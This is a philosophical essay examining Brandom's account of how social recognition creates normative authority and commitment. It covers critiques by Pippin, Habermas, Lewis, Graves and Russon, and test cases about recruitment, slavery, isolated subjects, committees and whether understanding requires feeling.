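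He also denies that people are passive. They have to experiment to find out how things are, and they improve their concepts as they do. When chemists measured copper's melting point, they learned about both the metal and what everyone who said "copper" had been committed to. So on Brandom's account, if everyone thought that a chanterelle could have true gills, they would be wrong about the norm because they would be wrong about the mushroom.

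If the world was conceptually structured before there were people, and using concepts is a normative matter, then norms seem to have existed before anyone had attitudes. Brandom avoids this conclusion by separating two claims. "If it rains, the ground gets wet" was true a billion years ago. "It is correct to infer 'The ground is wet' from 'It is raining'" follows from it only if those sentences mean what they do, and they meant nothing until people used them. So the norm depends on people as well as on the fact about rain. Brandom compares claiming to a particle detector. We might be unable to understand a certain particle without understanding the device that detects it, yet the device may show that such particles existed long before it was built.

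The most defensible version of Brandom's view gives attitudes a smaller role than the slogan "attitudes create norms" suggests. People's attitudes make speakers bound by what they say, but much of what this commits them to depends on the things they talk about, such as copper, rain and mushrooms, which is why they can all get it wrong. This works well for "copper", but it's less clear how it could work for norms about greetings, marriages or military service, where there is nothing like copper to be wrong about.

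Habermas raised a version of this point about morality. He feared that Brandom's normative facts would turn moral questions into a search for answers that already exist. Brandom replies that facts about commitments differ from facts about copper because people bring them about, for instance by promising. If bank clerks ought to wear neckties, that is a fact about what the clerks and their customers have committed themselves to. But this reply makes it harder to say that everyone might be wrong about what people owe one another. Brandom mentions two opposite ways to develop the theory but endorses neither. One is to deny that moral reasons form a distinctive kind. The other is to derive ethics from commitments people undertake just by giving and asking for reasons, such as a commitment to recognise other speakers. Any such commitments would bind a community even if none of its members acknowledged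 them.

Habermas also complained that Brandom treats the listener like a member of the public who assesses what a speaker says, rather than as the person being addressed, who has to answer yes or no. Brandom calls this "on the whole a fair characterization". He thinks people could make claims and draw inferences without expecting an answer, though he agrees that they usually do expect one. It follows that being bound by a claim doesn't require anybody to demand anything at that moment, though it does require somebody to keep score, which they could do silently.

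### Practices that only seem to bind

Brandom thinks there are some matters a community can't be wrong about. His examples in *Making It Explicit* are the greeting gestures of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, and who is really married. Fossen finds this too simple, and the long dispute about gay marriage supports him. Whether to greet people with the left hand or the right may be arbitrary, but people can argue about whether a matter is arbitrary. A community that treats its marriage rules as mere convention may already have commitments, for example about equality, that conflict with those rules.

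Brandom uses another example, a simplified version of an eighteenth-century British practice, to show that someone can undertake a commitment without realising it. A man who accepted "the queen's shilling" from a recruiting officer thereby joined the army. Officially the coin replaced a signature, since many recruits couldn't write. In practice, officers in disguise went round the taverns offering shillings to men who had drunk all their money, and the men found out what they had done when they sobered up.

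Robert Pippin, an American Hegel scholar, thinks the case of the drunk man shows a worse problem. Most people would say that the man wasn't committed to anything, whatever the officers thought. Pippin argues that Brandom can't say this, because on Brandom's account a commitment is whatever the existing practice makes it appropriate to attribute. If so, the theory implies that an established practice always settles what people are committed to under it.

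Fossen answers that there is no neutral fact about what a practice requires. He reads Brandom's social practice as a contest, like the *agon* of ancient Greece, in which the competitors also dispute what counts as doing well. Anyone who describes the recruiting practice is keeping score of it, and may conclude that it is *farcical*, meaning that its participants merely act as if it created real commitments. They may all expect the army to punish the man if he runs away, yet have no reason to think it would be entitled to. Fossen notes that Brandom himself puts "recruiting" in scare quotes.

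This shows that Brandom's theory leaves room for criticism. It doesn't yet show that the critic is right, because the officers can keep a score on which the man is a soldier, and they have the power to drag him aboard a ship, though that is different from having the authority to do so. The critic can go beyond setting her score against theirs by appealing to the officers' own commitments. They defend the shilling as a substitute for a signature, and a signature commits a man only if he has some idea of what he is signing, so by their own commitments they aren't entitled to the recruit. If they had simply claimed whoever took the coin, without offering that defence, she would have to find another of their commitments to use against them, and the theory doesn't guarantee that there is one.

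## Authority and responsibility, from obedience to mutual recognition

The recruiting officers had the power to drag a drunk man aboard a ship. Whether they had authority over him depends on what gives anyone authority over anyone else. In chapter nine of *A Spirit of Trust*, Brandom gives a history of answers to this question, from theories of obedience through theories of self-government to Hegel's theory of mutual recognition. He accepts Hegel's theory and thinks it keeps what was right in the others.

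### Commands from above

On the obedience model, people are obligated to do something because a superior has commanded it. The model began in theology, with God as the lawgiver. Medieval thinkers ranked everything in a great chain that descended from God through angels, kings and commoners to animals and minerals, and they took a creature's rank to be a fact that didn't depend on what anyone thought. Early modern philosophers looked for a more down-to-earth basis for authority. Hobbes appealed to power. John Locke thought that God may command people because he made them, and Richard Cumberland, an English contemporary of theirs, added that God wishes them well.

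For Hobbes and Locke, the word "superior" has factual grounds and normative consequences. A superior is stronger than you, or made you, so you ought to obey him. The word "Boche" worked in a similar way, and anyone who uses "superior" like this must also defend the step from the grounds to the consequences.

Pufendorf denied that strength alone gives a ruler authority. He agreed that a ruler needs the power to punish, because otherwise people would have no motive to obey, but held that the ruler must also deserve his position or have his subjects' consent. Brandom considers consent the more important idea, because it makes a superior's position depend on the attitudes of his subordinates. For example, if a sergeant may give orders because his soldiers freely enlisted, his authority comes partly from them.

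In 1706 Leibniz pointed out that a theory of obedience can't accommodate the idea that a superior has to deserve his position. Suppose the sergeant needs a right to command. That right is itself a normative status, so if every normative status comes from a superior's command, a captain must have given it to him, and a colonel must have given the captain his. The person at the top has no superior, so his own command would have to create his right to issue it. Leibniz called this a circle "than which none was ever more manifest". He could accept that sergeants create obligations by giving orders, but he argued that commands can't be the only source of obligation.

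The regress can continue even if authority rests on consent rather than command, because someone can still ask why people ought to keep their agreements. Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist whom Pufendorf followed, answered that this obligation gets its force from natural law. He based natural law on human nature, above all on a desire for company that people would have even if they didn't need one another. Pufendorf came closer to Brandom's view. He thought people "impose" most obligations and rights on a natural world that contains none, much as God creates natural things.

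Brandom isn't content with Pufendorf either, and an older dispute shows why. Thomas Aquinas held that even God's commands answer to reasons, which lie in the natures of the things he made, so God could not have made murder right. William of Ockham held that God's will alone makes anything right or wrong, so God could have made murder right. Brandom sees in Ockham the beginning of the modern idea that attitudes create norms, although for Ockham only God's attitudes counted. But Brandom thinks Aquinas was right that attitudes also have to answer to something, so he wants a theory on which people make their own obligations but can still be mistaken about what those obligations are.

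### Laws one gives oneself

Rousseau kept the idea of command and obedience but had the same person both command and obey. "Obedience to a law one has prescribed for oneself is freedom", he wrote in *The Social Contract*, where he applied the idea to a people who make their laws together. It also fits a student who resolves to practise the cello every morning and gets up at six to do it, since she imposed the constraint on herself.

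According to Brandom, Kant turned this definition of freedom into a test of whether an obligation is real. An obligation binds a person only if she has laid it on herself. A threat can force her to act, as a locked door can force her to stay in a room, but it doesn't obligate her. Each subject therefore has both the authority to make a commitment and the responsibility to comply with it, which the obedience model had divided between superior and subordinate. The authority and the responsibility depend on each other. If nothing the student did could count as breaking her resolution, she wouldn't have resolved on anything.

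Kant also changed the order in which philosophers usually discuss freedom. An empiricist first asks whether the student could have stayed in bed. If she couldn't, he concludes that she didn't act freely and isn't responsible for getting up. Brandom's Kant starts with responsibility, and counts her getting up as free if she was exercising her authority to commit herself.

This seems to let people off too easily, since a driver may never have resolved to spare pedestrians. Kant answers that anyone who undertakes commitments thereby takes on some she didn't choose. Making judgements about the world commits her to its being governed by laws, and acting on plans commits her to respecting the dignity of other rational beings. Brandom reports this answer without defending Kant's arguments for it. He values the idea that a person decides which particular commitments to undertake, but not everything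 that undertaking them involves.

### If I also decide what my commitment requires

On Tuesday the cello student oversleeps and decides that listening to a recording on the bus counts as practice. On Wednesday she decides that humming does. If she alone has authority over what "practise" requires, she can't break her resolution, because whatever seems to her to count as practice does count.

*Responsibility and the Unity of Self* (Graves, 2020) quotes a passage in which Brandom asks what holds a person's commitment fixed if its content depends wholly on her own activity. Brandom thinks Kant has no good answer. Kant says that concepts are rules that determine what a person has committed herself to, but he treats the rules as already definite before anybody applies them.

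A Kantian might say that the student has to keep her commitments consistent with one another. Graves argues that this is too weak. He imagines a believer who accepts everything that follows from a faulty proof of God's existence, and a dishonest man who carries out a deception with perfect consistency. The proof is still faulty and the man is still cheating. Kant can also criticize these two by appealing to the commitments that come with judging and acting as such. But those commitments are too general to help with the student, who can believe in laws of nature and respect everyone's dignity while humming on the bus.

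Someone who notices that people make their own norms may conclude that no norm really constrains anybody. Brandom calls this alienation and regards it as the characteristic illness of modern life, as fetishism was of traditional life. So he needs something to keep a commitment fixed without going back to a lawgiver above.

### Copper and chess

He finds it in a division of labour. A speaker has authority over whether to call a coin copper or manganese, but she doesn't decide what follows from the claim. In another passage that Graves quotes, Brandom says that the community has put metallurgists in charge of "the care and feeding of the concept" of copper. They administer the content of her claim, so they will hold her to the consequence that the coin melts at copper's melting point and won't allow her to add that it is an electrical insulator. The cello student's teacher can likewise administer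 the content of "practise" by telling her that humming doesn't count.

The metallurgists can be wrong too, since copper's melting point depends on the metal and not on them. But the metal can't replace them, because it can't object if the speaker starts using the word "copper" for nickel as well and says that this is what she meant all along. Other people can hold her to talking about copper, and whether what she says is true then depends on the copper.

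Brandom's other example is being a good chess player. Nobody becomes one by believing that she is. She can choose whose judgement counts, but those people then decide whether she is good. If she chooses everyone who knows how the pieces move, she will probably win their approval soon, but it will mean little, whereas if she chooses only grandmasters, she may never win it. Her choice gives them authority over her, and she can't withdraw it when she dislikes their judgement without giving up the standing she wanted.

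The chess example has a weakness, because winning a game doesn't depend on other players' esteem. A recluse who could beat every grandmaster would be a good player even if none of them had heard of her, so their esteem looks more like evidence of her skill than what makes her skilled. Club membership would fit Brandom's purpose better, because a person who has all the qualities the members look for is still not a member until they admit her.

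On Brandom's reading, Hegel holds that someone is a subject, with the standing to bind herself, only if people whom she treats as subjects treat her as one. Rousseau and Kant made the one who commands and the one who obeys equal by making them the same person. Hegel keeps two people and gives each both roles, so that each can hold the other responsible. Larger communities grow out of such pairs and need no sovereign to speak for them.

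### The argument for mutual recognition

Brandom (2007), in *The structure of desire and recognition*, offers a formal argument that connects recognition by others with self-consciousness, which he understands as recognising oneself as a subject. It has four premises:

1. A self is self-conscious, so a community of selves is one in which everyone recognises herself.
2. Everyone in the community recognises someone.
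3. Recognition in the community is *symmetric*: if Ann recognises Ben, then Ben recognises Ann.
4. Recognition is *transitive*: if Ann recognises Ben and Ben recognises Carl, then Ann recognises Carl.

The last three premises imply that recognition is *reflexive*, meaning that everyone recognises herself. Write xRy for "x recognises y" and take any member x. By premise 2 there is some y such that xRy. By premise 3, yRx. Premise 4 allows x to be the third person as well as the first, so xRy and yRx give xRx. For example, if Ann recognises Ben, she recognises everyone he recognises, including herself. By premise 1, the community then has what a community of selves requires. The proof needs premise 2, which Brandom mentions in a footnote, because a hermit who recognised nobody, and whom nobody recognised, would satisfy premises 3 and 4 without recognising herself.

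The proof is valid, but it shows only that mutual recognition is sufficient for self-recognition, and Brandom also wants to show that it is necessary. Suppose a woman recognises herself and nobody else. She recognises someone, the recognition is mutual because she is both parties to it, and there is nobody else to whom transitivity could extend it, so she meets every formal condition without anyone else.

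To exclude her, Brandom needs a further premise, that nobody can recognise herself except through somebody else. Ann's recognition of herself must then come through a chain that starts with her recognising another person, say Ben, and leads from him back to her. By transitivity, Ben recognises Ann. So at least one person whom Ann recognises also recognises her, which is how Brandom states his result.

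Brandom supports the extra premise by comparing one's own desires with other people's. A hungry animal feels its own hunger, which drives it to eat, but it can't feel another animal's. If it takes any account of the other animal's hunger, it has to treat that hunger as making eating appropriate for the other animal. Brandom concludes that creatures first encounter attitudes with authority, and not just force, in others. This may be how it happened, but a woman who buys bread for the morning just after dinner doesn't feel tomorrow's hunger either, and she still counts it as a reason. If people can take this attitude to their own future desires, they may not need anyone else to learn the difference between force and authority.

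### Why should recognition be transitive?

Friendship isn't transitive, and it isn't obvious why recognition should be. Brandom's explanation begins with an animal, which treats something as food by eating it and has made a mistake if it is still hungry afterwards. Suppose Ann sees Ben eat some yellow berries and stop looking for more. She takes him to have found food, and for Brandom this means that she becomes disposed to eat yellow berries herself when she is hungry. She has let his response have authority over hers. Brandom calls this *simple recognition*. It isn't transitive, because Ann could recognize a bear in this way, even if the bear had no idea that anyone else was looking for food.

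In *robust recognition*, Ann treats Ben as someone who can recognise others, and accepts the authority of those whose authority he accepts. If Ben relies on Carl's choice of berries, she should rely on it too, so robust recognition is transitive. Ann does not need a further level at which she recognises Ben as a recogniser of recognisers, because by relying on whomever Ben relies on, she already relies on whomever Carl relies on.

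This is a sensible account of how hungry people learn what to eat, but recognising someone as a subject seems different. When Lena claimed to have found a chanterelle, Omar could treat her as fully able to make claims without accepting this one. If she then mistook a scarecrow for a farmer and asked it for directions, Omar could still recognise her without recognising the scarecrow. Brandom allows for such cases by calling the authority provisional and defeasible. Premise 4 then holds only when nobody has a good reason to think a recognition was mistaken, and the conclusion has the same limit. This weakens the argument only slightly, since Ann will seldom have a reason to think Ben was mistaken in recognising her.

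Ann has to follow Ben only when he has responded successfully, as with the berries that relieved his hunger. Brandom says that people recognise others because they want recognition themselves, so a recognition succeeds if it satisfies this desire. Since Ann satisfies Ben's desire by recognising him, Brandom infers that all of Ben's recognitions now count as successful for her. This doesn't seem to follow, because Omar's respect for Lena, for example, won't get her the answer she wanted from the scarecrow.

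There is a better reason to accept a weak form of premise 4. To recognise Ben is to treat him as able to hold people responsible. If Ben demands that Carl repay a loan, Ann can't take the demand seriously while regarding Carl as the kind of thing that can't owe money. She must either accept that Carl can have debts or say that Ben was mistaken about what he lent his money to. So she has a reason to recognise Carl unless she can explain Ben's mistake, which is enough for the argument.

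But if transitivity determines only whom Ann is *committed* to recognising, it shows only that she is committed to recognising herself. A clerk may respect colleagues who trust her word completely and still not trust it herself. On Brandom's account she ought to trust it, and her colleagues can tell her so. He can accept this result because he thinks selves consist first of all in statuses like commitment. However, this means he has proved less about self-consciousness than readers might expect, since most people would say the clerk's self-doubt is part of how she is conscious of herself.

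### The master

Hegel's best-known story about recognition begins with a fight to the death. One fighter risks his life and becomes the master, while the other gives in to save his own and becomes a slave. Brandom takes the risk to stand for something more common, which is that people identify with whatever they would make sacrifices for. A samurai whose code required suicide had to destroy either his body or his identity as a samurai. If he refused to die, he had only ever been an animal that sometimes hoped to be a samurai. Someone who resigns from a job over a principle makes the same kind of choice. The master therefore gets something right, because by risking his life he shows that he is committed to more than staying alive.

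The master wrongly thinks that he can make himself whatever he takes himself to be. He wants others to acknowledge his authority, but he doesn't acknowledge that they have any, including the authority to acknowledge his. He is like a chess player who relies on applause from people whose understanding of the game he despises. The philosopher Russon credits Brandom with showing that people can fail to honour commitments that belong to their own attitudes. The master does this by wanting recognition from people whose recognition he considers worthless.

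Because he is responsible to nobody, he also can't commit himself to anything. If he promises to release a slave in spring, he can say when spring comes that he meant some other spring, and nobody has the standing to correct him. He is in the cello student's position with everything he says. He can still frighten people into doing things, but he can't give them his word, because nothing would count as breaking it.

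This is a good argument against a tyrant who answers to nobody, but most slaveholders answered to one another. They signed contracts with other slaveholders, borrowed money from them and sued them when they didn't pay. Recognition among them was mutual, so each of them could meet every condition in Brandom's formal argument. They lacked responsibility only towards the people they enslaved, and the argument doesn't specify how widely recognition has to extend.

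### How much of this is Hegel?

Brandom acknowledges that the history is his own, not Hegel's. Pufendorf is central to it, but Hegel's lectures on the history of philosophy treat him only briefly. The terms "authority" and "responsibility" are also Brandom's, his translations of Hegel's "independence" and "dependence". He similarly reads what something is "in itself" as a normative status and what it is "for" someone as a normative attitude. He admits that Hegel uses these terms in several ways but claims that the normative use is the basic one.

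Part of this lineage is less controversial. Keller agrees that Kant was the starting point for Hegel's social account of norms and that Johann Gottlieb Fichte was an important intermediary. Brandom also says that Hegel took the word "recognition" from Fichte and used it for a new purpose.

Lewis (2018), in *Hegel and the Ethics of Brandom's Metaphysics*, argues that Brandom leaves out the ethical side of recognition, which is essential to Hegel's account. On Lewis's reading, Hegel sees recognition as an ethical relationship and thinks people achieve freedom together when they relate to one another as equals. Brandom uses recognition mainly to explain how concepts get their content, and he presupposes the ideal case in which recognition is already mutual. This might not trouble Brandom as an objection to his interpretation, since he can take from Hegel what he needs. But Lewis also argues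 that without the ethical side Brandom can't distinguish legitimate norms from illegitimate ones. Whether Lewis is right depends on how Brandom's theory deals with people whose recognition is not mutual.

### Someone who has never met another person

In a philosophical tale by the twelfth-century writer Ibn Tufayl, a boy called Hayy is raised by a doe on an island with no other people, and works out a good deal of natural science for himself. On Brandom's view this couldn't happen. Nobody on the island can hold Hayy responsible for anything, so he can't commit himself to anything, and without commitments he has no concepts.

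Perhaps Hayy could hold himself to commitments over time. Brandom mentions that Nietzsche gave a person's later self mastery over what her earlier deeds meant. Suppose Hayy cuts a notch in the bark of every tree with poisonous fruit. A year later he finds a notch on a harmless tree and corrects his mistake. The common-law judge also answers to predecessors who are mostly dead and can't complain about how she reads them. If she can be responsible to them, it isn't clear why Hayy can't be responsible to his earlier self.

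Brandom could reply that the judge has living colleagues who don't share her habits. Hayy might slowly begin to notch trees whose fruit merely tastes bad, and wrongly remember that he had always done so. A companion could tell him that the notch used to mean poison, but alone he would never find out. This shows that company makes people much better at noticing when they have drifted, but not that Hayy had no standard to drift from, and poisonous fruit will make him ill whether or not he has company.

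If a subject is by definition someone whom others can hold to her word, Hayy isn't a subject, but only because of the definition. Brandom makes the stronger claim that Hayy can't think. The formal argument doesn't support this, because a person who recognises only himself satisfies all the argument's conditions. The claim therefore depends on the extra premise that self-recognition has to come through others.

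### An enslaved person whom her owner refuses to recognise

Imagine an enslaved woman, Ruth, whose owner insists that she is property and no more able to undertake commitments than his plough. If recognition creates the standing of a subject, his refusal to recognise Ruth seems to take away her standing. The theory would then give him the kind of authority that it says a master can't have.

Brandom can avoid this result in most real cases. He requires recognition in return from only *some* of the people Ruth recognises, so her owner has no veto. She and other enslaved people make promises to each other, settle quarrels and expect each other to keep their word.

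The owner's conduct also contradicts what he says. He asks Ruth what she saw, gives her instructions she has to interpret, and punishes her for lying. He wouldn't treat a plough this way. Slave codes in the American South were inconsistent in the same way. They put enslaved people on trial for crimes but barred them from testifying against white people. Ruth had legal responsibility but almost no authority, the reverse of the master's position. But nobody can be responsible for breaking a rule unless she can understand it, so lawmakers relied on a capacity in enslaved people that they officially denied.

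The transitivity of recognition also helps Ruth. If the owner recognises his sister, and his sister recognises Ruth, he is committed to recognising Ruth. Refusal isn't transitive, so the owner's refusal to recognise Ruth doesn't commit his sister to refusing too. He can still say that his sister is mistaken about Ruth, as Omar said about Lena and the scarecrow. But he would then have to explain her mistake, and his habit of punishing Ruth for lying would make that hard.

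A child whom nobody has ever recognised is a harder case. Suppose a captor has raised her in a locked room and never spoken to her. Most people would say she is entitled to recognition. But if she has this entitlement before anyone recognises her, at least one normative status doesn't come from recognition. Leibniz made the same objection to the theory that every status comes from a command.

Brandom could take his answer from Kant, who thought that the dignity of rational beings is a status people must acknowledge, not one they confer. Brandom praises Kant for seeing that statuses have authority over attitudes as well as the reverse, and says that Hegel preserved this insight. But he would have to say what the child's claim rests on. The obvious candidate is her capacity to learn to give and ask for reasons. She already has that capacity in the locked room, so it would give her a claim on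 other people that none of them had created.

### A community that recognises wrongly

Suppose that nobody in a certain town, including the women, accepts a woman's word about money, though the men and women recognise one another in everything else. If authority exists only where people acknowledge it, the women have none over money, and it seems that nobody can say the town is mistaken. Lewis calls this consequence *social positivism*. By his account, Brandom has made social practices immune to criticism from both participants and outside observers.

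The word "immune" is too strong. A visitor keeps her own score, as the critic of the queen's shilling did, and she can use the townspeople's other commitments against them. For example, the men might leave the household accounts to their wives and never check the sums.

Lewis's worry about legitimacy is harder to answer. A critic who thinks the town is wrong about copper can heat some copper. If she thinks it is wrong about women, she can test whether women are reliable about money. If they are, the town has ignored good evidence, which would show that the townspeople are bad judges of competence. It wouldn't show that they have wronged anyone, because a town that ignored a reliable barometer would make the same mistake without wronging the barometer.

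Lewis looks for the missing part in Hegel's idea of freedom. He distinguishes genuine responses to authority from illegitimate ones, and holds that a response is genuine only among people who have achieved equality and can determine their own lives. On this test, it matters why the women accept the rule. If a woman who objected would lose her home, her acceptance gives the rule no legitimacy. Pufendorf had already required that people consent of their own accord. Lewis thinks this repair requires Brandom to give up his aim of a single account of reasons that covers both copper and justice, because a norm can be valid in Brandom's sense without being ethically valid.

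Graves comes to a similar conclusion by another route. He thinks Brandom explains well how judgements answer to objects, but that moral obligations have little to do with describing objects correctly. He proposes adding an idea from the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who derives obligations from people's practical identities, such as being a parent or a citizen, and from what it takes to act as a unified agent. This could make things worse for the women in the town. One of them may think of herself above all as a dutiful wife and conclude that she should leave money matters to her husband. Korsgaard answers that valuing any such identity commits a person to valuing her own humanity and everyone else's. If that argument works, the women have a complaint against the town even though none of them has made it, and whether or not anyone there has recognised them.

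## What makes one subject, and what this says about consciousness and moral status

Other people's recognition can give someone the standing to bind herself, but it doesn't settle which commitments are hers. Suppose Nora thinks the island ferry leaves from pier two and her brother Colin thinks it leaves from pier four. At least one of them is wrong, but they can disagree for years, and neither is obliged to resolve the disagreement. If Nora tells one friend pier two and another pier four, however, she has to take back at least one of those claims. For Brandom, this difference in responsibility is why Nora is one subject and she and Colin are two.

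### Repairing conflicts

Brandom calls subjects "loci of account" and compares them with objects. A pure copper coin can't also be pure nickel, although the coin next to it can be. Similarly, each subject, in his word, "repels" incompatible commitments. Unlike the coin, Nora can contradict herself, but she is one subject because she *ought* to resolve the conflict, whether or not she does. Being a subject can't require actual consistency, because nobody is completely consistent.

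Her judgement about pier two came with three duties. She has to give up whatever conflicts with it. She has to accept what follows from it, for instance that her mother, who is waiting at pier four, will miss the ferry. She also has to have a reason for it, such as the notice she read at the harbour.

The duties don't determine what Nora should give up. She could drop pier two, or she could keep it and withdraw what she told her other friend. According to Brandom, people identify with the commitments they keep and sacrifice the others, and so partly make themselves who they are. He concludes that such beings "do not have natures, they have histories". This fits a woman who thinks of herself as honest and discovers that she has been padding her expenses, since she can repay the money or stop thinking of herself as honest. It seems overblown for the ferry, since Nora will just look at the notice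 again and be the same person afterwards.

A duty to remove every conflict would also be too strong. Someone who writes a field guide to four hundred mushrooms may have good grounds for each entry and still sensibly say in the preface that some entries must be wrong. Her claims can't all be true, but deleting an entry at random would be silly. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. It seems better to say that she has to repair a conflict once somebody can show her where it is. This fits Brandom's picture of a task that never ends, but it means that a person can be entitled to a large set of claims that can't all be true.

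The account is also circular. Nora has to repair a conflict between two commitments only if both are hers, but both are hers only if she has to repair the conflict. In daily life, people escape the circle by looking at bodies, and they record whatever comes out of Nora's mouth under her name. This works so well that it's easy to forget that score could be kept differently.

### Self-deception, memory loss and a committee

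Victor tells everyone he has stopped drinking, and he believes it. He also keeps a bottle behind the paint tins in the garage and makes sure his wife never has to fetch the paint. Some philosophers explain people like Victor by dividing them into a part that deceives and a part that is deceived. If these parts were two subjects, Victor would have no inconsistency to repair, because two subjects may disagree. His wife attributes both the denial and the hiding to one subject, and she seems right to.

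Brandom's distinction between having a commitment and acknowledging it helps her here. By saying he has stopped drinking, Victor commits himself to having no bottle to hide, so his wife can show him that his conduct doesn't fit what he says. It is less clear that hiding the bottle commits him to anything. If he doesn't acknowledge any plan to go on drinking, perhaps he only has a habit and a false belief about it. Brandom also doesn't explain how Victor manages not to notice, which is what a psychologist would most want to know.

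Brandom's view differs from Locke's on memory loss. Locke held that a person extends as far back as her consciousness of her past actions. He also called "person" a forensic term, meaning one used to assign actions and the credit or blame for them. Brandom in effect keeps the forensic idea without requiring memory. If a woman forgets after a head injury that she borrowed £500 from a colleague, she still has to repay it, even if she has to learn about the debt from old messages, as she would learn about a stranger's.

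Dementia is a harder case for Brandom's account. A man says every morning that his wife is coming to lunch. His daughter reminds him that she died, and he accepts this and stops laying the table, but by the next morning he has forgotten. He can repair a conflict within a conversation but can't make the repair last. His daughter will probably stop holding him to what he says. On Brandom's account, he may then be a subject only for short stretches, or only about some matters. Even if this accurately describes how far he can answer for his claims, it would be a terrible guide to what his daughter owes him.

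A committee raises the opposite problem, because it can have commitments that none of its members has. Suppose a three-member parish council has to decide whether to close a footbridge. The members all agree that they should close it if it's unsafe and they have the legal power to do so, and otherwise leave it open. They then vote on each question.

| | Is the bridge unsafe? | Does the council have the power to close it? | Should the council close it? |
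|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Clive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the council contradicts itself if it adopts the majority's answer to each question. To avoid this, it could vote on only the first two questions and accept what follows from those answers. It would then close the bridge, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group can be an agent whose judgements don't simply copy those of its members.

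The council is a subject by the test of who has to repair the conflict. Neither Beth nor the others have anything to correct in their own views, yet residents can reasonably demand that the council make sense of its three answers. The council can also hold others responsible, such as a contractor who left the handrail loose. Brandom's complaint against treating a whole community as a judge doesn't apply, because the council has meetings and rules about who speaks for it.

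The council's members do all its reasoning, but none of them can answer for the combination of results by defending their own vote. So "the council" doesn't seem to be just shorthand for its members, and it seems right to accept it as a subject with a narrow range of commitments, about things like bridges and budgets. If so, one body can speak for more than one subject. When Beth reads out the council's decision, her words commit the council, and she may then say that she disagrees with the decision.

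### Understanding without feeling

The council's members have feelings, but the council itself presumably doesn't. Under Brandom's definition, this doesn't count against its being a subject. He explains sapience in terms of commitments and reasons, and he once remarked that "experience" wasn't one of his words.

When Brandom does use the word "experience", he uses it in an unusual sense. In his 2007 essay on desire and recognition, he takes it from Hegel as a name for discovering that one's commitments conflict and then repairing them. He also says that self-consciousness is "not a kind of inner glow". His theory doesn't explain why coffee tastes of anything at all, and a theory of understanding doesn't have to. But he also uses "consciousness" and "awareness" for the abilities he is explaining, so a reader could easily think he has explained more than he has.

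In *A Spirit of Trust*, Brandom describes sapience as "a condition of our kind of sentience". This might mean that sapience is a state that human sentience is in, or that people couldn't feel as they do unless they had concepts. The second, stronger claim has some merit, because a man who knows that pain in his left arm can be a sign of a heart attack will experience it very differently from how a dog experiences a sore leg. But the remark is about *our* kind of sentience, so it doesn't imply that every creature that feels has concepts, or that everything with concepts must feel.

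Whether something could understand without feeling anything is a different question from whether it could think without being able to sense. Philosophers have long disputed the second question. Aristotle, Aquinas and Hume all tied thought closely to the senses, while Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that there could be "pure thinkers", who think but have no senses. A pure thinker might still have feelings, such as boredom, and a burglar alarm senses movement but presumably feels nothing.

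Brandom is stricter than Chalmers about the senses, at least for words like "copper" and "red", whose meaning he ties to perception. A speaker may not need every such link to perception herself. A woman blind from birth can say that her front door is red because her neighbours told her, and if someone challenges the claim, she can refer them to her neighbours. Brandom's account of deference allows this, though it isn't obvious how many senses she could lose before deference stopped working. The philosopher Ryan Simonelli argues that language models could in principle have sapience without sentience.

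Brandom's theory doesn't require a subject to have feelings. He was willing to accept observers who are all like chicken-sexers, with no experience they could cite in support of their reports. But a subject without feelings might still be impossible because of some fact that the theory leaves out.

The most plausible candidate is caring. A speaker who loses people's trust has a reason to change her behavior because she minds losing it, and perhaps nothing can mind without feeling. Brandom can answer that losing people's trust changes what she can do by giving her word, whether she minds or not, just as a bankrupt person who doesn't mind being bankrupt still can't get a loan. But this explains only why the penalty is real, not why anybody would try to avoid it, and a practice whose members were all indifferent to their standing probably wouldn't last. Brandom's account of where recognition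 comes from addresses this, because it begins with wanting something.

### From hunger to commitment

Iron responds to damp by rusting, but nothing counts as success for iron, so it can't get anything wrong the way a hungry dog can. Brandom analyses the dog's situation into three elements: a desire (hunger), an activity (eating) and what a thing counts as for the animal (food). Hunger makes the dog eat and also provides a check on the result. A dog that swallows a wax apple and is still hungry has reason to leave wax apples alone, in a sense of "reason" that doesn't require the dog to have concepts.

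Desire also makes it clearer what an animal is responding to. Brandom borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a rat learns to walk three steps to a bar and press it for a treat when a note sounds. The rat might have learned to go to the bar, or to take three steps and lower its paw. Both descriptions fit everything it has done so far, just as many formulas fit 2, 4, 6, 8. But if we moved the rat six steps away, we would expect it to walk to the bar, because the bar gets it the treat. Desire therefore gives animals a good deal more than the squawking parrot had, and Brandom's habit of comparing animals with thermostats looks careless.

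Brandom then applies the three elements to dealings between animals. Another creature that can treat things as food replaces food, recognising that creature replaces eating, and a desire to be recognised by others replaces hunger. Nobody can satisfy this desire alone, which is how he gets from appetite to mutual recognition. The last step is from desire to commitment. Hunger stops when the animal has eaten, but someone committed to being recognised keeps that commitment after others have recognised her.

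Brandom's parallel with eating is weakest at the point where his argument most needs it. Eating relieves hunger by filling the stomach, but recognising Ben does nothing, by itself, to make Ben recognise Ann. People who crave recognition often try boasting or threats instead. Brandom shows that if Ann's desire is satisfied by someone she recognises, their recognition is mutual. He gives less reason to think that such a desire would make an animal recognise others.

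Some of what Brandom writes suggests that a subject must have a living, desiring body. He proposes that, in the most basic case, a creature can recognise another as treating things as food only if it eats too. An animal that needed nothing couldn't begin to recognise others in this way. He also calls the samurai's animal life a necessary condition of there being a samurai.

But he calls it a *merely* necessary condition, like the oxygen in the air. A samurai needs oxygen because he is a human being, and it would be odd to conclude from this that anything that can make a promise must breathe. The proposal about eating also covers only the most basic case. People who have never smoked can tell that a stranger patting his pockets outside a pub is looking for a lighter. And Brandom describes being a self in terms of undertaking responsibilities and assessing correctness, without mentioning appetite.

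Russon (2020), in *Desire, Recognition, and Freedom in Brandom, A Spirit of Trust*, reads Brandom's construction as a naturalistic account of one natural body responding to another. He objects that it takes for granted what most needs explaining, because a samurai identifies with an ideal code of conduct and Brandom doesn't say what an agent must be like to have ideals. Russon's own example of freedom is Epictetus, the Stoic philosopher who had been a slave. Epictetus could experience himself as bound by reason whether or not anybody acknowledged him as an equal. The objection doesn't depend on Russon's account of freedom. Hunger can teach a dog to avoid wax apples, but much more is needed to explain how a samurai can identify with a code that requires suicide.

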